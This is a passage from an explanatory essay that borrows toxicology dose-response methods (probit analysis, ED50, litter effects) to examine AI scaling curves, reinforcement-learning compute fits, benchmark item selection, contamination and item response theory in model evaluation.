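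An insect's tolerance also depends on the poison. An aphid that survives 10 mg per litre of the deguelin concentrate might die at the same concentration of rotenone. But chemists can make rotenone again years later, so its ED50 can serve as a lasting reference. Training recipes change with almost every major model, so an item threshold measured for one recipe soon has little practical use.

Relative potency can also depend on what the experimenter tests. Finney notes that the relative potencies of insecticides may differ entirely between insect species, and that drug assays on animals have sometimes ranked preparations in the opposite order from their effects in people. A training recipe with more computer code in its data might likewise save a lot of compute on programming tasks and none on questions about everyday life. The estimate of 6 times a year uses a single capability score, which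 averages over such differences.

### Model families as dosing experiments

A family of models trained with one recipe at several sizes resembles a poison tested at several doses. Truong and colleagues used DataDecide, an unusually systematic set of such families. It includes models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, for each of 25 mixtures of training data. Because every mixture covers the full range of sizes, its effect can be separated from the effect of scale.

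The small models are used to predict which mixture will be best at 1 billion parameters. If the lines for two mixtures are parallel, the one that is better in small models stays better in large ones, but if the lines cross, it can be worse in large ones. Truong and colleagues therefore counted how often extrapolation from smaller models ranked a pair of mixtures correctly.

Their method worked well on tests such as MMLU and the science questions of ARC Challenge. They found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and attribute this to questions so alike that they hardly separate the models. These experiments show that researchers can assign compute as a dose in small training runs, but not that the lines stay parallel up to the size of the leading models, which use vastly more compute.

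### Reinforcement learning at measured doses

Khatri and colleagues controlled the dose more closely still. They kept the starting model and the training problems fixed and measured performance as reinforcement learning went on. Their curve is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R is the success rate, R₀ is the floor and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Correcting for the floor and ceiling as before, with P = (R − R₀)/(A − R₀), gives

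logit of P = B × (ln C − ln C_mid)

This is the straight logit line that Berkson fitted to bioassays, with C_mid as the ED50.

In the largest experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. Its ceiling was 0.645 whether the fit started at 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours. With a power law, the usual curve for earlier stages of training, the ceiling was 1.0 or 0.74, depending on the starting point.

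This is good evidence for the sigmoid over the power law, though the prediction covered only a doubling of compute, on a part of the curve that was already flattening. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when performance rose quickly and almost in a straight line. They therefore provide little evidence about the bottom of the S-curve, where toxicologists had so much trouble determining safe doses.

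The points on each curve come from one model at successive stages of training, whereas a toxicologist gives each dose to a different batch of insects. An accident early in the run can affect every later point. To measure this kind of variation, Khatri and colleagues trained three models with the same recipe and found that the estimated ceilings varied by no more than 0.015 in either direction.

The design also let them compare recipes, and the results show why there may be no single figure for how much compute one recipe saves over another. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised one recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. At the lower precision, no amount of compute would reach a success rate of 0.55, so the compute saving at that rate is undefined. Pharmacologists deal with such cases by distinguishing a drug's potency, which concerns the dose needed for a given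 effect, from its efficacy, the largest effect it can produce.

Recipes with nearly the same ceiling can differ in slope. Changing only the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, lowered the slope B from 2.01 to 1.77. If both curves had the same midpoint, the recipe with the lower slope would need 16% more compute to achieve 90% of the possible gain and 36% more to achieve 99%.

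Some training curves cross. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. Larger training batches had a similar effect, so a short trial would have favoured the wrong setting in both cases. A much larger model also did better than the 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. GPU-hours of reinforcement learning are therefore a usable dose only when the starting model and these settings stay fixed.

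### Later tests of the curve

An October 2026 follow-up by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found the ceiling harder to predict. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and a second copy on the same problems plus some coding. They fitted the sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 training steps, and both had an average R² above 0.99.

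They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling. The model that also trained on coding levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better. Nobody could have told from the first 200 steps which curve would predict better. Predictions were also more accurate on mathematics than on coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, had fitted their curves only to problems like those used in training.

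Cheng and colleagues also derive both curves from a simplified model in which reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to choose strategies that work. In their derivation, each curve is a close approximation over a limited range of compute. This result helps explain why both fit so well but gives no reason to expect either to hold far beyond the data.

Other results in the study conflict with fixed thresholds, under which a model should never lose the ability to solve an item that it could solve at a lower dose. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's single-attempt success rate but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. That share can fall only if the model became less likely to solve some problems. The competition has just 30 problems, so a few rare successes could account for the change,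 but the same pattern was the most common one in the study, especially in mathematics.

On BoxNet, a set of reasoning tasks that the original model rarely solved, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. The same mathematics training also had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma, a Google model. On many tasks outside mathematics, the extra dose of reinforcement learning raised one model's score and lowered the other's.

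## Whether test items are a sample from a population

Probit analysis treats the batch of insects at each dose as a sample from a defined stock, such as a laboratory colony of aphids. Finney assumes that the insects are chosen at random and respond independently of one another. If a dose would kill a proportion P of the stock, the standard error of the proportion killed in a batch of n is then √(P(1 − P)/n). Each dose gets a new batch, so an unusually hardy batch affects only one point on the graph.

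Benchmark authors write or choose their items, and nobody has a list of all possible programming problems to draw from at random. Every model answers the same items, so if those items happen to be hard, every model scores lower, and the points can still lie on a smooth curve.

Suppose that item thresholds have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude of compute, and a benchmark contains 50 items drawn at random. Their average threshold would typically differ from the population's by a factor of about 1.4. Testing more models on the same items would not reveal this error, whereas a toxicologist gradually averages out the corresponding error by testing more batches.

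### What an error bar refers to

A model that solves half of 200 items has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points by the formula above. The standard error describes how much the score would vary if someone repeatedly drew 200 new items from the same population. It is a reasonable guide if the items came from a fixed procedure that could produce thousands more. For a hand-picked set of questions, it is unclear what the population would be.

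Someone who cares only about these 200 items needs to know how much the score would vary if the model attempted them again. If the thresholds are fixed, the score would not vary. If the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error is 2.9 points, because p(1 − p) averages 1/6 over the items instead of 1/4.

### Comparing two models on shared items

Sharing items makes it easier to compare two models, because an item that both solve or both miss does not affect the difference between their scores. Let b be the number of items that only the first model solves and c the number that only the second solves. Then

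difference = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model solved 3,253 items, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 3,239. Although the totals differ by only 14, there were 2,158 items that only one of the two models solved, 1,086 of them by Phi-3 and 1,072 by DeepSeek.

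The difference is 0.24 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.81. Treating the scores as two separate samples would give a standard error of 0.92, so pairing helps only a little when models disagree this often. If the models had disagreed on only 14 items, all in Phi's favour, the published totals would have been the same, but the difference would have been nearly four standard errors. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs results for individual items, and this paired comparison requires them.

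If every item had a fixed threshold on one scale of capability, DeepSeek would have solved nothing that Phi missed, yet it solved 1,072 such items. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since many of the items are multiple-choice, but the models' results also differ systematically between tasks.

### Broods, litters and groups of questions

Insects in a batch do not always respond independently. In Finney's example, each batch comes from a single brood. Insects from one brood have similar tolerances, so the death counts vary more between batches than the formula allows. Changes in temperature between batches have the same effect.

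Finney illustrates the remedy with an experiment in which J. R. Busvine exposed grain beetles to ethylene oxide. A concentration of 15.8 mg per litre affected 17 of 30 beetles, but 18.2 mg affected only 7 of 27. The points scattered widely about the probit line but showed no sign of curving away from it. After Finney combined the sparsest batches, chi-square was 19.74 with 5 degrees of freedom; chance alone would give about 5. He divided 19.74 by 5 to get a heterogeneity factor of 3.95 and multiplied all the variances by it, which nearly doubled the standard errors.

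Because the factor is itself uncertain when it rests on so few batches, Finney also replaced the usual 1.96 standard errors with 2.57. The 95% interval for the median effective concentration widened from 16.5 to 18.2 mg per litre to 15.3 to 19.6, and he thought even this slightly too narrow.

In studies of birth defects, toxicologists call this problem a litter effect, because fetuses in one litter share a mother and her dose. For groups of m individuals whose responses have a correlation ρ within each group, the variance of the overall percentage is multiplied by

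1 + (m − 1)ρ

The variance of a group's total is the sum of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Each covariance is ρ times as large as a variance, so the total's variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the group's members were independent. Busvine's batches averaged 29 beetles, so a correlation of only about 0.1 would explain a heterogeneity factor near 4.

Benchmark items often come in groups, such as five questions about one passage. With 200 items in groups of five and a correlation of 0.3 between items in the same group, the variance of the score is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as it would be for independent items. The benchmark carries as much information as 200/2.2, or about 91, independent items. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points instead of 3.5.

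An evaluator can estimate the standard error of a model's score without knowing how strongly items in the same group are correlated. With 40 groups of equal size, the evaluator calculates the model's score on each group and divides the standard deviation of the 40 scores by √40. To compare two models, the evaluator does the same with the difference between their scores on each group, which cancels out the difficulty of a passage that is equally hard for both. This method requires a record of which items belong together, and it is unreliable with very few groups.

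Finney's extreme case is a batch in which every insect responds or none does, so the batch provides no more evidence than a single insect. Luo and colleagues found an AI counterpart in Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench Hard task with 250 yes-or-no questions. A model called BgGPT got all 122 questions right where the answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong where it was "No". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did exactly the reverse. Their scores of 49% and 51% look like those of models at the midpoint of an S-curve. But each model would get these results by giving the same answer every time, in which case the 250 questions would provide little more evidence than two.

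AI models are often related, like test animals from the same litter. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that most of the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, are adaptations of a few base models. A curve fitted to 1,000 such models may therefore rest on far fewer independent cases.

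### Difficulty by selection

Insects in a stock differ in tolerance before anyone tests them, whereas the spread of difficulty on a benchmark comes from its developers' choices. Truong and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of difficulty at 0.19 for BoolQ and 0.29 for HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 for a benchmark whose items ranged smoothly from easy to hard. They consider such differences a property of the benchmarks.

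Benchmark creators often want a benchmark that current models have not mastered. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) lists BIG-Bench Hard among several benchmarks whose creators responded to high scores by concentrating on harder items. Suppose the creators start with the 1,000 items of the earlier example, whose thresholds are centred on 10²⁴ FLOP with a spread of one order of magnitude, and remove every item that a model at 10²⁴ FLOP can solve. If the thresholds are sharp, 500 items remain.

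| Training compute (FLOP) | Score on all 1,000 items | Score on the 500 items kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 16% | 0% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 0% |
| 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 69% | 38% |
| 10²⁵ | 84% | 68% |
| 10²⁶ | 98% | 95% |

The selected benchmark's curve starts abruptly at 10²⁴ FLOP, where it is steepest, and flattens from there. Filtering the items reduces the standard deviation of their thresholds from 1 order of magnitude to 0.6, so someone who reads the slope as the spread of difficulty in the subject would underestimate that spread.

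If chance also affects each attempt, filtering creates a false improvement. With the mixture of lasting differences and chance used earlier (s = 0.6, t = 0.8), the filtering model would solve about 38% of the retained items on a second attempt, since it had failed many of them through bad luck. Another model of equal ability might do even better, because the items were not chosen for its particular weaknesses. So when a new model scores well above zero on a benchmark that its predecessors failed, part of the gain may come from the selection.

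Training on test items, which researchers call contamination, changes difficulty after the authors have finished. Suppose that a fifth of the items and their answers are in a model's training data and the model memorises them. If it would otherwise have solved 40% of the benchmark, it now scores

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%

The correction for leaked test items has the same form as Abbott's correction for natural mortality. If a model has memorized the answers to a random 20% of the items, contamination adds 18 points to a score of 10% but only 2 points to a score of 90%. A toxicologist can measure natural mortality on untreated insects. The nearest equivalent for an evaluator is a set of new, unpublished items of the same kind, and the share of leaked items may differ from one model to the next.

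### A benchmark as a distribution of difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, set out this dependence on the authors' choices mathematically. If z_i is the difficulty of item i and s(z) is a model's success rate on items of difficulty z, then the model's score is

score = (1/n) × Σ s(z_i)

A benchmark of n items gives each item a weight of 1/n, so the overall score depends on how many items there are at each difficulty. Two models might do equally well on easy items but differ by 20 points on hard ones. A benchmark with 80% easy items would show a difference of 4 points, and one with equal numbers of easy and hard items would show 10.

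Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For most benchmarks, they ran 12 language models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters and gave each model up to 32 attempts per item. For agent benchmarks, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models. They fitted the simplest item response model, which gives all items the same steepness, and rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1.

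Sun and colleagues then compared each benchmark with an even spread of items. They measured the mismatch as the average distance the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to be evenly spread. This distance ranged from 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard to 0.178 for ScienceQA, and it was at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks. They also prove a limit on how much a mismatch can distort a comparison between two models. If the gap between the models changes by at most half a percentage point for each hundredth of the difficulty scale, ScienceQA could misstate their average gap by up to about 9 percentage points.

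Sun and colleagues also measured the widest stretch of the scale without any items. It covered at least a tenth of the scale on eight benchmarks, and 22% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition math problems. Small benchmarks naturally have wider gaps, but HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, had a gap of 17%. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to such a gap can go undetected however often one repeats the test. To narrow the gaps, they had a language model rewrite existing items to a chosen difficulty. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the benchmark's three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

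An even spread of difficulty is a convention, which Sun and colleagues defend as a neutral default when nobody knows which difficulties matter. A company choosing a model for routine work would want to test it on mostly routine items, just as a toxicologist wants to test insects like those in the field. The argument about gaps is also hard to reconcile with how they measured difficulty. In their item response model, a rise in ability improves a model's chances on items of every difficulty, so the improvement cannot be confined to difficulties within a gap. Gaps matter only to the extent that real improvements depart from that model.

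### Whether an item has one difficulty

An insect's tolerance to one poison may be a poor guide to its tolerance to another, and an item that is easy for one AI model may be hard for another of equal overall ability. Phi and DeepSeek had almost the same total score but differed greatly on individual tasks. Phi got 92% of the questions about adjective order right and 22% of those about geometric shapes, while DeepSeek got 56% on both.

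Luo and colleagues represented such differences by placing models and items on a two-dimensional map. Their formula is

logit of P = θ + β − distance

where θ is the model's overall performance, β is how easy the item is, and the distance is between the model and the item on the map. An item's difficulty therefore depends partly on which model attempts it.

For a subset of 100 models, they hid some answers and predicted them from the rest. Including the map reduced the average prediction error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332. Even without the map, the predictions allowed each model to do better or worse on particular tasks and particular correct answers. The gain was moderate, but it is good evidence that an item's difficulty varies across the models in the study.

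Some of the variation comes from how researchers score the answers. Items with the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or option A, tended to lie close together on the map. In a separate experiment with 18 models and four benchmarks, this grouping was stronger when researchers scored the models' preference among option labels than when they scored the full text of the options. An item's apparent difficulty for a model can therefore depend partly on the scoring procedure, as a cat's tolerance to digitalis depended on how fast the drug was injected.

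When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of correct answers from the scores, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places. The adjusted ranking may not be more accurate, since in the separate experiment a similar adjustment for option labels moved the ranking further from the one obtained by scoring the full text.

Whether one difficulty scale is enough depends on the range of tasks. Krumdick and colleagues tested 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks, and predicted results on unseen tasks better with several abilities per model than with one. After only 16 items, their predictions for 112 unseen tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models and six benchmarks, and got better results with one ability per benchmark than with several. A single benchmark covers less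 varied tasks, and a statistical model with more abilities also needs more data.

### What item response theory adds

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every model from the same table of right and wrong answers, so its results depend less on which items a benchmark includes. Suppose one model gets 73% on items one unit easier than average, and another gets 27% on items one unit harder. With the basic logistic formula and a discrimination of 1, both have average ability, although their raw scores are 46 points apart.

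This comparison then no longer requires the items to be a random sample. But the formula has to describe them correctly, and results on different items have to be independent after accounting for ability and difficulty. Five questions about one passage can violate this independence, as can insects from the same brood. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends item response theory for AI benchmarks but warns that independence may be a more doubtful assumption for some of them.

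Fitting individual items also shows which ones are worth running. An item with discrimination a contributes information about a model's ability of

a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of solving it. With a = 1, this is 0.25 for an item that the model solves half the time and 0.01 for one that it solves 99% of the time. The most useful items are therefore those near the model's own midpoint, for the same reason that toxicologists learn most about the ED50 from doses near it.

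Hofmann and colleagues chose each item according to the model's earlier answers, so that weak models got easier items than strong ones. On the general knowledge test MMLU, their estimates fluctuated less during training than scores on random samples with fifty times as many items. The estimates also predicted rankings on a related benchmark better than those scores did.

Many existing items carry little information about current models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and finds many that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails. A post on the paper reports that, with data from 192 models, 1% to 3% of the questions were enough to predict performance on the full set. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between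 models, and that recent gains were mostly on the difficult tasks.

These methods came from human testing, where many people usually answer relatively few questions. AI benchmarks often have thousands of items and only a few dozen models, whose abilities may fall into clusters. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether the estimates stay reliable under these conditions. They simulated results from item properties and ability distributions based on six real benchmarks, so they knew the correct values. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared four estimation tools under three common item response models.

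The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable item properties and model rankings, particularly when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. An item response analysis can therefore produce difficulty estimates that look precise but are wrong, and a leaderboard full of adaptations of the same base models is a likely place for this to happen.

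Sun and colleagues used only 12 models, chosen across a wide range of ability, to estimate item difficulties for most of their benchmarks. They fitted the data by Markov chain Monte Carlo, then refitted them with one model left out at a time and judged the estimates stable. This shows that no single model determined the results, but not how the items would rank for models of a different kind. Allowing up to 32 attempts per item makes each model's success rate more precise but doesn't add models to the sample, just as repeated tests on 12 beetles wouldn't add beetles.
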